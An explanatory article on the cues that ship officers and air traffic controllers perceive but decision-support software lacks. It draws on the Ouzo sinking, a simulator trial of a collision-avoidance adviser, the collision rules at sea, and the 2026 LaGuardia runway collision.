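# What human operators perceive that automated advisory systems cannot

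## What an advisory system receives and what its operator perceives

An advisory system, often called a decision-support system, is software that recommends an action to a person, the operator, who then decides whether to take it. Aviation and nuclear power have used such software for a long time, and versions of it now help ships' officers avoid collisions, doctors judge a patient's chances and social workers screen calls about child abuse. Operators usually have other sources of information. A ship's officer looks out of the bridge window, an air traffic controller hears pilots and drivers on the radio, and a nurse sees the patient's face. Some of what they learn never reaches the software, and people disagree about how much that matters.

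An officer on watch can see a vessel that the ship's radar does not show. In the early hours of 21 August 2006, the passenger ferry Pride of Bilbao was south of the Isle of Wight on her way to Spain, and her radars showed no yacht ahead. The officer of the watch then saw one only 300 metres off, according to Yachting Monthly's *Ouzo deaths could have been prevented, says MAIB report*. He tried a last-minute manoeuvre, saw a red light and then possibly a white one astern, concluded that the yacht was safe, and carried on to Bilbao. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) later traced the ferry's movements from her recorded data and came to the firm opinion that the yacht was the Ouzo, and that the ferry had either hit her or passed so close that the wash swamped or capsized her. All three of the Ouzo's crew died.

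Neither the radar nor the view from the bridge provided good information that night. Yachts of the Ouzo's size and construction reflect radar very poorly, as MAIB's *Flyer to the Merchant Shipping Industry* explains, and a moderate or rough sea weakens the echo further. At least one of the ferry's radars was also using automatic clutter control, which filters out echoes from waves but can also hide small targets. The lookout had been on the bridge for nine minutes, and his eyes were still adapting to the dark. His light-sensitive glasses blocked at least a fifth of the light, and stray light on the bridge made it even harder to see. Still, the only warning the bridge received came from looking out of the window. Practical Boat Owner noted from the findings that the ferry had reached a waypoint a few minutes earlier and turned slowly towards the yacht. Software that relied on those radars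 to track traffic would have had no basis for advising against the turn.

### From sensor to advice

A recommendation from a real system shows why a missing echo matters so much. Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) is a collision-avoidance adviser from the marine-technology company Wärtsilä. Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, tested it with nineteen Swedish navigators in a bridge simulator. In one scenario, a ship named Alpha has land on her starboard (right-hand) side. She is overtaking a second ship, Charlie, 2.9 nautical miles away, while a third, Bravo, approaches head-on from 12.3 miles away.

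On Alpha, a gyrocompass measures her heading, a log measures her speed and GPS gives her position. Charlie and Bravo each carry a radio transponder that broadcasts the ship's name, position, size, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A data link carries all this to the AIM workstation, which also holds the chart, Alpha's planned route and figures such as her turning radius.

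The model then projects the other ships' movements, assuming they keep their present course and speed. If one of them will come too close too soon, the model searches for a change of course or speed that keeps Alpha clear and complies with the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The advice depends on the settings for "too close" and "too soon", which the researchers chose as half a nautical mile and 24 minutes. Wärtsilä did not disclose the algorithm in detail.

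AIM's main recommendation for Alpha was a turn to port (left), past Charlie. The screen shows a recommended manoeuvre as a line on the chart with alternatives beside it, and a "play ahead" function runs the manoeuvre forward in time. If the officer accepts a change of course and the autopilot is following the route, the ship turns automatically. AIM keeps calculating if the officer does nothing, and soon offers a different recommendation.

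Information that an advisory system never receives cannot affect its advice. Some systems deliberately use few inputs. *A COLREGs-Compliant Decision Support Tool to Prevent Collisions at Sea* (2023) describes a tool that relies on AIS because AIS is mandatory and the tool can therefore be used almost anywhere. However, not every vessel carries AIS; small yachts, for example, often do not.

### What the operator adds

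The usual account of how operators use information comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. In 1995 she described three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) applies her definition to air traffic controllers. A controller perceives the positions and altitudes of two aircraft on the display, understands that they are at the same altitude on converging tracks, and projects that they will conflict if both carry on.

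A failure at any level can spoil the result. On the Pride of Bilbao, the officer's perception came late, and he then misinterpreted a light he saw astern. Software can do some of this work better than people. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* that navigators in the AIM trial valued "play ahead" above almost everything else because they found it hard to work out in their heads how a manoeuvre would unfold.

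Operators cannot always say what they have perceived. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that he meant the hunches and informed guesses that people cannot state in formal terms. His example was that most people can pick out a face they know among thousands, but few could explain how. A tacit cue is a sign that an operator acts on but cannot fully put into words or enter as data. The National Research Council credits skilled controllers with a keen sense for subtle cues that something unusual is about to happen. But much of what only operators perceive is easy to put into words, such as a yacht ahead.

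X stands for the inputs, which are all the data an advisory system receives about a case. U stands for private information about the case, which the operator has and the system does not. In the simulator, X consisted of Alpha's own data, the chart, the route and the AIS reports, while U included the view from the bridge.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) uses a related but wider category, "unobservables" (Z), which covers all features that influence an outcome but are unavailable to the model. An operator may have access to some of these features, while others are unavailable to both operator and model. U, the information available only to the operator, can also include details with no bearing on the outcome, so a long list of such information does not show that it is useful.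 Operators also do not always know which information the model lacks. Staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline told interviewers that they were unsure what information their model had.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest reason a system's reasoning can lack a cue is that no sensor measures it. The officer saw the Ouzo's light, but none of the ferry's radars picked it up. In an example from Holstein and colleagues, a physician may notice a change in a patient's emotional state from how the patient looks and talks, while the software relies on the bedside monitors. New sensors can narrow this gap. Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships, tested a camera-based system from the company Orca AI on a container ship during a five-day Mediterranean voyage. According to GeoGarage (2026), the system detected close, faint targets that did not always appear on traditional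 equipment. The test covered only one ship on one voyage, but the Ouzo was the same sort of target.

In other cases an instrument measures the cue, but the data do not reach the advisory system. Wärtsilä designed AIM to take in radar tracks, and the simulator bridges had radar, but for technical reasons the researchers could not connect the two. The navigators could therefore consult radar data that AIM did not receive. Holstein and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in intensive care, where a model predicts from brain-wave recordings whether a comatose patient will recover, while the physician also has test results from the patient's records that the model does not receive.

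The collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026 involved a gap of this practical kind, though in a warning system rather than an adviser. A controller had cleared a fire truck to cross a runway, and an Air Canada jet hit it, killing two pilots. The controller knew about the truck from the radio. FOD News, citing investigators' preliminary findings, reports that the truck carried no transponder and that the airport's surveillance system could neither track it reliably nor warn of the collision. Fortune (2026) later covered the addition of transponders to emergency vehicles. The controller's knowledge of the truck did not prevent the accident. An operator can know a fact and still fail to act on it in time, particularly when traffic is heavy and another aircraft has an emergency, as happened here.

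A system may also receive the necessary data but be unable to interpret them. AIM had the position, course and speed of every ship in Alpha's scenario. A navigator can work out from these that Charlie must keep clear of Bravo and will probably turn to starboard, which changes the situation for Alpha, but AIM considered each ship only in relation to Alpha. The navigators wanted a view of the whole traffic situation, including encounters between other ships, and Aylward and colleagues report that AIM could not provide it. Another sensor would not have helped, because AIM already had the data it needed. The humans may not have done much better. The participants said that relations between other ships were important, but Weber and colleagues found that they did not seem to think these relations through in much detail.

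Finally, some facts can't be observed directly by anyone, the most important being what another person intends to do. AIM assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, whereas navigators infer intentions from the rules, the geography and their experience. The recorded tracks suggest that most navigators on Alpha expected Bravo to notice the land beside Alpha and Charlie and turn far enough to give them room, although there were too few runs for a statistical conclusion.

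Such inferences are often wrong. Before each run, the participants wrote down what they expected the other ships to do, and Weber and colleagues compared these predictions with the actual tracks. Of 109 predictions, 48 were right, 19 were roughly right and 42, or 38.5%, were wrong. The conditions were easy in some respects, with three ships, calm weather and good visibility, but seven of the nineteen participants were students and the ships had almost no radio contact. Despite these mistakes, the navigators carried out their own plans with at most moderate changes in 51 of 58 cases. The comparison does not show whether people predict better than AIM's assumption, because the researchers did not score that assumption against the same tracks.

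These differences call for different remedies. A camera may pick up a light that radar misses, and a cable or a transponder can deliver data that already exist. Both are engineering problems. Data that a system receives but cannot interpret call for a better model. More equipment helps only indirectly with intentions. A transponder on the LaGuardia truck would have shown where it was, but not whether its driver would stop at the red warning lights. According to Fortune, the truck drove past them. Several navigators in the AIM trial proposed that ships should exchange their planned routes. The system would then receive a declared plan instead of having to infer one, but Aylward and colleagues point out that any projection from it still assumes that ships follow the data they broadcast. The operator and the system must both infer what a ship or driver will do, and the operator's advantage,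 if any, is having more signs to infer it from.

There are three views on how much these gaps matter. One is that the cues only operators perceive are indispensable, and that advice given without them will sometimes be dangerous. Another is that these cues add little, because operators often misread them or misjudge their importance. The third is that the cues matter for now, but better sensors and models will capture them.

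## The case for the operator: ship navigation

The view that operators' cues are indispensable is easiest to defend at sea. Under the collision-avoidance rules, the right manoeuvre often depends on what another ship is about to do, and an officer on the bridge can judge this from more than positions, courses and speeds.

### What the rules leave to the officer

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" (quoted in Rowell, 2020, *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data to Determine Appropriate Stand-On Vessel Maneuvers*), so an officer who watched only an AIS display would break the rule. Weber and colleagues acknowledged that the AIS data they fed to AIM fell short of what the COLREGs require, but accepted this because the simulated sea had no wind or current.

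Rule 8 requires the manoeuvre to be positive, made in ample time and carried out with due regard to good seamanship. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship's crew to notice, and officers should avoid a string of small changes. The rule gives no figures, but a guide by Cockcroft and Lameijer, which Rowell cites, recommends a turn of at least 30 degrees and preferably 60 to 90.

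Under Rule 17, a stand-on vessel must first hold its course and speed. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. If it is under power and acts at this stage in a crossing, it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side, if circumstances allow. Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must act. The rule gives no distance or time for either stage, so the officer has to recognise when each one begins.

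Rule 2 qualifies all the others. A crew that neglected a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances cannot defend itself by citing the other rules. The crew may also depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. An adviser could follow Rules 8 and 17 exactly and still recommend an action that a good officer would refuse to take.

Much of this vagueness is useful. A completely rigid set of rules would be endlessly complicated, as Dreyer points out in *Safe Vessel Operations* (2023), a study of how navigators interpret the COLREGs. But vagueness also allows the legal reading of a rule to differ from the customary one. Navigators then feel pressure to follow both custom, to avoid collisions, and the law, to avoid prosecution if something goes wrong. Dreyer warns that ships under computer control could make encounters dangerous by following the legal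 reading too strictly.

### A crossing with twenty minutes to run

An example shows what the data leave open. Own ship, as seafarers call the vessel they are on, heads north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles to the west and 4 to the north, heads east at 12 knots. In 20 minutes each will cover 4 miles, and both will arrive at the same spot.

Collision-avoidance equipment expresses this in two numbers. CPA is the closest distance at which the ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until then. With east and north as the two directions, the other ship's position relative to own ship is r = (−4, 4) miles and her relative velocity is v = (12, −12) knots. The standard formulas then give:

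TCPA = −(r · v) / (v · v) = 96 / 288 hours = 20 minutes

CPA = |r + v × TCPA| = 0

The other ship has own ship on her starboard side, so she must give way and own ship must hold course and speed. If she does not give way, own ship will eventually have to turn. The initial positions, courses and speeds are the same in either case, so the officer cannot tell from them whether she will give way.

The table shows how close the ships would come if one or both turned after ten minutes, when they are 2.8 miles apart. It assumes for simplicity that the ships turn instantly and keep their speed.

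| Own ship | Closest distance if the other ship holds course | Closest distance if the other ship turns 60° to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | 0 | 1.4 miles |
| Turns 60° to starboard | 1.4 miles | 2.4 miles |
| Turns 60° to port | 1.4 miles | 0 |

A turn to port works well if the other ship does nothing, but if that ship gives way at the same moment, the turn puts the two ships back on a collision course with about seven minutes left. This danger is why Rule 17 warns against turning to port.

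A turn to starboard keeps the ships apart in both cases, but Rule 17 requires own ship to wait, because the officer of the give-way vessel is planning around own ship's present course. There may also be no room to starboard. In AIM's test scenarios, land or a prohibited military area often restricted that side. Own ship's officer has to judge how long to rely on the other ship to give way, and use that judgment to choose between holding on, slowing down and turning.

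Waiting for the other ship's track to change is a slow way to settle the question. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of AIS data from Norwegian waters in which ships acted, on average, about 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach, though the timing varied widely. So a ship still holding its course with 20 minutes to go is behaving normally.

In 1990 the researcher Donald Taylor examined this period of doubt using 72 simulator observations from twelve mariners. Rowell reports that give-way vessels most often turned at around 3.5 miles and stand-on vessels at around 2 miles. At the speeds in the example, those distances correspond to about twelve and seven minutes before the collision. Taylor estimated that in about 9% of cases the stand-on vessel would turn first, even though the give-way vessel would have turned later.

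Another researcher, M. K. James, objected that Taylor had treated the officer's trust as constant. It ought to fall as the other ship comes closer without turning. James modelled this with Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that p is the officer's initial confidence that the other ship will give way, and G is the share of ships intending to give way that would have turned by now. If the other ship has not turned, the confidence that remains is:

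p(1 − G) / [p(1 − G) + (1 − p)]

James started from a confidence of 0.9 that the other ship would turn, and found that the stand-on vessel turned when this confidence had dropped to 0.2. On these figures, the officer waits until about 97% of the ships that were ever going to turn would have done so.

Knowledge about the other ship changes this calculation even when the geometry stays the same. Chauvin and Lardjane studied 62 crossings between ferries and cargo ships in the Dover Strait. According to Rowell, ferries that had to give way manoeuvred in 94% of cases, and cargo ships in 67%. We can use these percentages as the starting confidence that a ship will give way, and assume that both kinds of ship time their turns alike. By the time 90% of the ships that intend to give way would have turned, a ferry that has not yet turned still has a 61% chance of giving way, compared with 17% for a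 cargo ship.

This supports the operator's case, but AIS data can include the type of ship, so software could make the same adjustment. The officer has an advantage over the software only with some further sign of what this particular ship will do.

### What an officer can see, hear and expect

Small craft are the clearest example of private information at sea, because many broadcast nothing and some, like the Ouzo, barely show up on radar. Navigators also allow for boats that nobody has detected yet. Dreyer interviewed two fast-ferry captains and six pilots in Norway about how they choose a safe speed. These navigators expected more traffic near ports and towns, and more pleasure boats on days such as the national holiday. Where small boats were likely, they would slow down or try another route in advance. They also found leisure craft less predictable than ships with professional crews,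 and so harder to cooperate with.

By the same reasoning, they sometimes expect to meet nobody. On a dark night with poor visibility, a gale and waves cluttering the radar, they assumed that small boats would stay in harbour, and they did not slow down in case they met one. That may be right on nearly every such night, but the conditions that make a small boat unlikely also make it hard to detect if one is there.

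At night, a ship's lights show which way she is pointing. A ship under power carries a red light on her port side and a green one on her starboard side, along with white lights on her masts and at the stern. In the crossing example, own ship's officer would at first see the other ship's green light. If the other ship turned 60 degrees to starboard, her bow would swing past own ship and the officer would see her red light instead. By day, the officer can judge which way she is pointing from her aspect, the angle at which her hull appears.

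A ship's heading changes before its course does, so the officer may see a turn begin before it shows up in the course. This advantage is smaller when the ship broadcasts its heading over AIS, as many ships do. Rowell found that most vessels with no heading in their AIS data were recreational or of unknown type, and she describes the rate of turn that ships transmit as unreliable. Seeing a vessel's aspect is therefore most valuable for small craft and for ships whose equipment works badly.

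A ship's wake can give similar hints. It curves when the ship turns, and the bow wave shrinks when the ship slows down. Seafarers can see both, but the support for using them as cues comes from practical experience. The AIM trial did not measure whether officers notice these signs early enough to change a decision.

An operator can learn over the radio what another crew believes is happening. In September 2013 the chemical tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait. The coastguard's radar suggested that she was on the bank, and an operator called to ask whether everything was all right. In the conversation, which Rowell reproduces, the ship's officer reported an engine problem. When the operator asked how much water there was under the keel, he paused and then said about ten metres. Radar had already shown where the ship was, but only the officer's answers showed that he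 did not know he was aground, which took him 19 minutes to realise.

The Ovit's crew had missed better cues than these. The navigator overlooked the electronic chart system's warning that the planned route was unsafe. The lookout saw lights but did not recognise that they marked the bank.

Talking to another ship also carries risks. Official guidance warns officers against using the radio to avoid a close encounter, and Weber and colleagues note that in a significant number of collisions, investigators found that one or both crews had been trying to do this. A hesitant or confused reply may be a good reason to distrust the other ship, but the call takes time that the officer may need to manoeuvre.

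Much of what navigators know is about local waters and their own vessel. Dreyer's interviewees preferred to steer by eye along the Norwegian coast, using lights and other marks on the shore, and turned to radar and electronic charts mostly to check for traffic. They said that a navigator who knows an area well can find the way even if the equipment fails. Having less to check also left them more attention for other ships. They knew that wet snow produces false echoes on radar, and that some ships barely steer at the five-knot limit in certain ports, so slowing down can make them less safe.

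When Dreyer asked navigators to rank the factors behind a safe speed, some named one, such as fog, then withdrew it, saying that everything depended on the situation. They doubted that anyone could draw a general flowchart for the decision, although one thought it might be possible for a single vessel in a single place. This is close to what Polanyi described, since the navigators were confident in their judgement but could not reduce it to a procedure.

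The interviews cannot show that the judgement is correct. The group was small and partly chosen for convenience, and Dreyer, who has worked as a watch officer, did all the analysis alone. Most of the quotations are composites that convey the general view. Some choices the navigators described had little to do with private information. Full speed was their default, and those on passenger vessels sometimes felt pressure from the timetable to go faster than they thought safe.

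### Customs that depart from the rules

An officer may also know local customs that an adviser does not. Rowell used AIS records to study ship behaviour in Puget Sound, in the north-western United States, where ferries cross the lanes used by cargo ships. On the route between Seattle and Bainbridge, she compared 319 encounters between two ferries with 51 between a ferry and a cargo ship. When a cargo ship was nearby, the ferries took a slightly longer, curved route that passed behind it. They seemed to plan this from the start, and Rowell found few of the large, obvious turns that Rule 8 describes.

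Other habits conflicted with the written rules. Two ships that meet head-on should each turn to starboard and pass port side to port side, but ferries often passed starboard to starboard. Ferries bound for Bremerton crossed the traffic lanes at about 70 degrees, although Rule 10 requires an angle as close to 90 as practicable. Rowell found no dangerously close encounters in her data. She suggests that the ferry captains and the local pilots who guide cargo ships know each other's habits well enough to manage without strict compliance.

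Chauvin and Lardjane concluded that in the Dover Strait the faster ship tends to keep clear, whichever ship the COLREGs require to give way. A ferry captain may therefore turn early even when the ferry is officially the stand-on vessel. A local officer familiar with this custom would expect the turn, but an advisory system based only on the COLREGs would predict that the ferry will hold its course.

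These findings make a good argument for local knowledge, but Rowell discovered the Puget Sound customs in AIS data, the same kind of data that collision-avoidance software receives. A system that lacks this knowledge today could learn it from past tracks. The officer's advantage is more secure where a custom is new or rare, or where it depends on who is on the other ship's bridge.

Some departures from the rules are harder to justify. In 1973 John Kemp used a radar simulator to compare experienced mariners with people who had never been to sea. When another ship approached on the port bow, which made their own ship the stand-on vessel, the experienced mariners behaved less predictably than the beginners. Kemp concluded that different levels of understanding of the rules could make collisions harder to avoid.

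A more recent exercise supports the same conclusion. In *Why do ships 'zig' when they should have 'zagged'?* (2023), Window, who heads the Nautical Institute's academy, describes 26 simulator runs in which two qualified officers shared a bridge but were not allowed to communicate. Another ship approached on a steady bearing from 12 miles away, in visibility of 3 miles. Each pair could have passed it at a distance of one mile, but only one pair did. In 22 runs, one officer cancelled or worked against the other's avoiding action, and some pushed their colleague away from the controls.

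The officers knew the rules, and all scored full marks on the relevant questions in a test afterwards. Yet some had turned to port, against Rule 17, and all believed their first action had been appropriate. One explained that in that sea area it was "easier to slide to port to give everyone room". None had taken into account that the other ship was out of sight, which meant the separate rule for restricted visibility applied.

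Window suggests that the officers were settling for whatever seemed good enough to avoid a collision. The setup was artificial, since two people do not normally command a ship together in silence, and poor visibility removed the visual cues officers would otherwise use. But the exercise shows that what an experienced officer takes for local practice may be a habit that a colleague on the same bridge does not share.

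### What navigators made of AIM

The AIM trial had navigators sail simulated scenarios with and without software that lacked most of these cues. The nineteen participants worked in groups of three, with each person steering one of the ships. The groups sailed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, for a total of ten runs without AIM and eleven with it. Nobody sailed the same scenario both ways. Participants had ten minutes beforehand to study the traffic and write down a plan, as they would when taking over a watch. At the end of the day, each group discussed the trial with the researchers for about an hour.

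According to Aylward and colleagues, the participants all agreed that AIM did not have seamanship and that no algorithm could. They found the word hard to define, but their definitions all included a good overview of the situation, including how one's own actions would affect other vessels. AIM had no such overview because it considered each ship only in relation to its own. One participant said that experienced navigators ask themselves what would happen if, for example, the engine stopped, and that they would not use many of AIM's suggestions in real life.

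AIM's advice to stand-on vessels caused particular confusion. In one scenario, the ship Charlie only had to hold her course while two others kept clear of her, but AIM still displayed a manoeuvre, and some participants wondered why. Weber and colleagues explain that the suggestion was to carry on for at least 15 minutes and change course or speed only after that, as a last resort if the others failed to act. If a ship had to stand on for one vessel and give way to another, AIM disregarded the first duty and dealt with the second. It also never suggested that a stand-on vessel move early to make things easier for everyone, which some participants expected Charlie to do.

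AIM sometimes applied the rules more accurately than the navigators did. In another scenario, Bravo was crossing Alpha's path and had to give way. Several navigators thought Alpha was overtaking Bravo, which would have required Alpha to give way instead. The angle between the ships was close to the borderline between crossing and overtaking, and AIM calculated it, while the navigators judged it by eye.

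The participants liked AIM despite their criticism of its seamanship. Almost all found it easy to use, and one compared it to having a co-pilot. Aylward and colleagues think ease of use explains part of the appeal, because the maritime industry has few systems designed around their users. The navigators were happiest when AIM's suggestions matched their own plans. They were more forgiving later if this happened early on, but tended to dismiss AIM if its first suggestions contradicted their plans, and some called it potentially dangerous. They may also have been inclined to like it from the start, since 15 of the 19 had said before the trial that they were positive or very positive about such advice.

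Weber and colleagues compared the navigators' written plans with AIM's main suggestion at the start of each run and found the same type of manoeuvre in 40 of 55 cases (72.7%). Many of the remaining differences within those 40 were in timing, as the navigators preferred to see how the situation developed before making a larger turn. The researchers also checked 29 cases for signs that AIM had influenced the navigators. In 11, the navigator probably dropped the original plan and followed AIM. There was no sign of influence in 16, and the other two were unclear.

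The high level of agreement could mean that the navigators' extra knowledge made little difference. Aylward and colleagues suggest instead that three ships in calm weather and good visibility left little need for seamanship, since the navigators could usually find an answer from the rules alone. The participants said that they would rely on AIM less in busy traffic, where they would rather look out of the window and use radar. The trial did not include the conditions in which the navigators' cues should matter most, so it does not show which explanation is right.

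The trial's evidence about seamanship is also limited to opinions given in a group by men who had all trained at Swedish maritime academies. The researchers did not test whether ships sailed more safely with AIM or without it. A simulator shows only what its designers include, so it may leave out details of another ship that an officer would notice at sea. The trial is good evidence of what navigators believe they contribute, but much weaker evidence of how often that contribution prevents an accident.

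Navigators often guessed wrongly what other ships would do, but this never led to an unsafe situation because they made small corrections as the encounter unfolded. This suggests that they may need less foresight than their own account implies. Their flexibility could be as valuable as any cue available only to them. However, AIM also updated its advice continually, and the trial did not compare its updates with the navigators' corrections.

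Designers have since built some of the navigators' judgement into the software. *Holistic collision avoidance decision support system for watchkeeping deck officers* (Szłapczyński, Szłapczyńska et al., 2024) presents a system that uses a survey of navigators to estimate when an officer would want to take avoiding action or, on a stand-on vessel, would expect the other ship to do so. It also shows how long a chosen manoeuvre will remain possible. In the crossing example, such a system could show the officer that the other ship's turn was overdue and how many minutes were left for own ship to act. But the survey records what navigators generally expect, so estimates based on it cannot account for the confused answer that the ship to the north-west has just given on the radio.

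## The case for the operator: air traffic control

An air traffic controller tells crews what to do, whereas a ship's officer has to work out what another crew will do. Giving instructions usually makes traffic easier to predict, but pilots and airfield drivers sometimes mishear an instruction, misunderstand it or find that they cannot carry it out. Much of the information that controllers have and software lacks is therefore about what each crew has heard and how likely it is to comply.

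### What controllers learn from the window and the radio

Tower controllers manage runways and taxiways and can look out of the window. Approach controllers line up aircraft arriving at busy airports and work from radar displays. Both talk to crews by radio.

Looking out the window helps controllers most where the display is poor. A vehicle without a transponder may appear on the screen only as a flickering echo when its headlights are easy to see from the tower. However, the National Research Council points out that a busy view of taxiways and parking areas has the same drawback as a cluttered radar screen. The more controllers have to scan, the more likely they are to miss something important.

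Pilots repeat each instruction over the radio so that the controller can check it. This readback shows what the crew believes the controller said, which no radar can measure. If a controller tells a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet and the pilot reads back 4,000, the controller can correct the mistake at once. Software that follows only the aircraft's altitude cannot detect the mistake until the aircraft descends past 5,000 feet.

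Controllers can miss errors in a readback because they tend to hear the one they expect, which the National Research Council calls the "hear back" problem. A pilot and controller can also finish an exchange with different ideas of what they agreed. According to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*, a pilot and a controller argued over the radio in October 2026 about whether the controller had cleared the jet for takeoff. Another crew, approaching an intersecting runway, had to break off its landing.

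A slow or uncertain readback might warn a controller that a crew is confused or overloaded, even when the words are right. This tacit cue is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The National Research Council's account of voice communication is mostly about how it goes wrong, and cites research that found that breakdowns in passing on information were the largest single cause of air traffic control incidents.

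The idea that controllers anticipate non-compliance has better support. A pilot who does not know that an inconvenient instruction is due to other traffic may be slow to follow it, and a crew that is busy or close to bad weather may struggle to follow it at all. Controllers who understand this can watch for a missed turn or descent, which is easy to overlook on a radar display because the aircraft carries on as before. Software that receives aircraft positions but not controllers' instructions cannot tell whether an aircraft is ignoring an instruction or following one.

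### An approach controller on automated conflict resolution

Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, asked what this kind of knowledge means for software that routes aircraft away from each other and from storms. In February 2014, they held three unstructured interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each with one senior controller from the approach control centre for Southern California, who had more than 20 years' experience. One interview took place at the centre, where they could watch and listen to live traffic. They noted actions that made sense only with tacit knowledge, and cases where the mathematically best solution might not suit the people who had to carry it out.

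The algorithms the researchers had in mind calculate either the shortest or the safest path around bad weather. Neither calculation accounts for how close to a storm a particular crew is willing to fly. The researchers suggest that cargo crews may be willing to fly closer than crews with passengers. If so, the shortest path could take a cautious crew closer than it is willing to go, while the safest path could delay a bolder crew unnecessarily. They raised this possibility before the interviews, and the controller's own examples concerned other things.

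One controller knew that a particular airline's aircraft tended to keep their speed up on approach, so controllers had to plan their spacing around it. The controller also knew that the crews of two cargo aircraft, a heavy jet and a light plane, came to San Diego from different places and preferred to land close together. The researchers thought this might save ground staff and delivery trucks from waiting. The controller also knew where military and private traffic was likely to get in the way and where local agencies tended to impose temporary flight restrictions.

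At Gillespie Field, a smaller airport nearby, a new satellite-guided approach brought arriving aircraft head-on towards aircraft departing to the north-west. Controllers could turn departing aircraft west once the aircraft had climbed high enough, but this took extra coordination because the military controlled the airspace there. Departures waited on the ground for about 20 minutes, a delay that had not existed before the new approach. Someone who did not know about the military airspace could not explain the wait from the aircraft's routes alone.

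Some of this information could eventually be available to software. An airline's habit of flying fast will show up in radar records, and software could learn it from them, much as Rowell found the customs of Puget Sound ferries in AIS data. Airspace restrictions can be entered as data. It is harder to infer that two cargo crews want to land together, although their company could declare it.

The controller's preferred order of arrivals depended entirely on information that software can also be given. Aircraft leave turbulent air behind them, so a light aircraft needs more room behind a heavy one than a heavy one needs behind a light one. Under the standards that Surakitbanharn and colleagues list, the required gap is 6 nautical miles for a light aircraft behind a heavy one, 4 for a heavy behind a heavy, and 3 for any aircraft behind a light one. If two heavy and two light aircraft arrive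 alternately, with a heavy one first, the three gaps add up to 15 miles. Putting both light aircraft first reduces the total to 10. A first-come, first-served system will miss this reduction, but any software that receives the aircraft types could find it.

Non-compliance makes a stronger case for the controller. Much of the work with arrivals is slowing aircraft down and checking that they have slowed, and some crews do not or cannot comply. An aircraft that stays too fast may catch up with the one ahead, so the controller takes it out of the queue and finds it a new place. But if the leading aircraft slows down after the controller told it to hold its speed, the controller has to remove the aircraft behind it, even though that aircraft's crew did nothing wrong.

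Suppose two aircraft are both flying at 180 knots, 4 miles apart, and must stay at least 3 miles apart. If the leader slows to 140 knots too early, the gap shrinks to the 3-mile minimum in 90 seconds. A controller who suspects that this crew will slow early can leave 5 miles between them, which doubles that time to three minutes. Software that assumes compliance would accept the 4-mile gap and respond only once the leader's speed began to fall. Leaving the extra mile every time would avoid the problem but waste runway capacity, so it matters whether the controller can tell which crews need it.

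The interviews do not show how accurate this controller's expectations were, because the researchers did not compare them with what aircraft then did. Nor did they measure how much delay good guesses prevented. They say they did not intend to draw general conclusions, and they recommend repeating the exercise with several controllers at several centres. The algorithms they discussed are also more than a decade old. The study does provide a list of things a designer could check for in a current system.

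### How the LaGuardia collision happened

The collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026 is much better documented. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it second by second from radio recordings, tracking data, surveillance video and the aircraft's recorders, and published its findings so far in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

After abandoning two takeoffs, the crew of a United Airlines jet declared an emergency near one of the terminals. Seven vehicles left the fire station to help and needed to cross runway 4. Two controllers were in the tower, which was normal for the late shift. The controller responsible for taxiing aircraft was busy coordinating the emergency, so the runway controller had taken over the radio for both jobs.

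The crew of the vehicle that was supposed to lead the convoy called the tower at 23:35:47, but another transmission blocked the call. They tried again 34 seconds later. The crews then agreed that the crew of Truck 1, a fire truck, would speak for the group, and Truck 1 moved to the front. The table shows what followed, including the jet's distance from the point where the truck would cross.

| Time | Air Canada jet | Truck 1 |
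|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | Controller clears it to land, five miles out | Still at the fire station |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles away | Waits about 460 feet from the runway as red warning lights come on |
| 23:37:04 | 4,400 feet away, 130 feet up | Controller clears it to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 3,700 feet away | Crew reads back the clearance and moves off |
| 23:37:12 | 2,550 feet away, 30 feet up | Controller tells it to stop, but it keeps accelerating |
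| 23:37:17 | Touches down 1,450 feet away | Passes the line where vehicles wait, at 24 mph |
| 23:37:20 | Begins braking | Controller calls again, with the truck just over 100 feet from the runway |
| 23:37:22 | 400 feet away, at 122 mph | Enters the runway at 30 mph |

The jet hit the truck about two seconds later. The controller had cleared them onto the same piece of runway less than two minutes apart. Both crews had followed his instructions, and the truck crew's readback did not help because the mistake was in the clearance.

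LaGuardia's surveillance system, ASDE-X, should have warned the controller. It combines radar echoes from the airport surface with transponder signals and data from other air traffic systems. A transponder's signal identifies the vehicle, and several receivers can locate it by comparing when the signal reaches each of them. Radar echoes don't identify the object they come from, so to predict a collision, the system has to link successive echoes from the same object into a track and compare it with that of an approaching aircraft.

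None of the seven vehicles had a transponder. They were waiting close together and moving around, so their radar echoes kept merging and separating, and ASDE-X could not form a track with enough confidence. The display showed two targets on the taxiway instead of seven. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) adds that, in a replay of the data, neither target moved onto the runway. Without a track for Truck 1, the system could not compare its path with the jet's, and no alert sounded in the tower.

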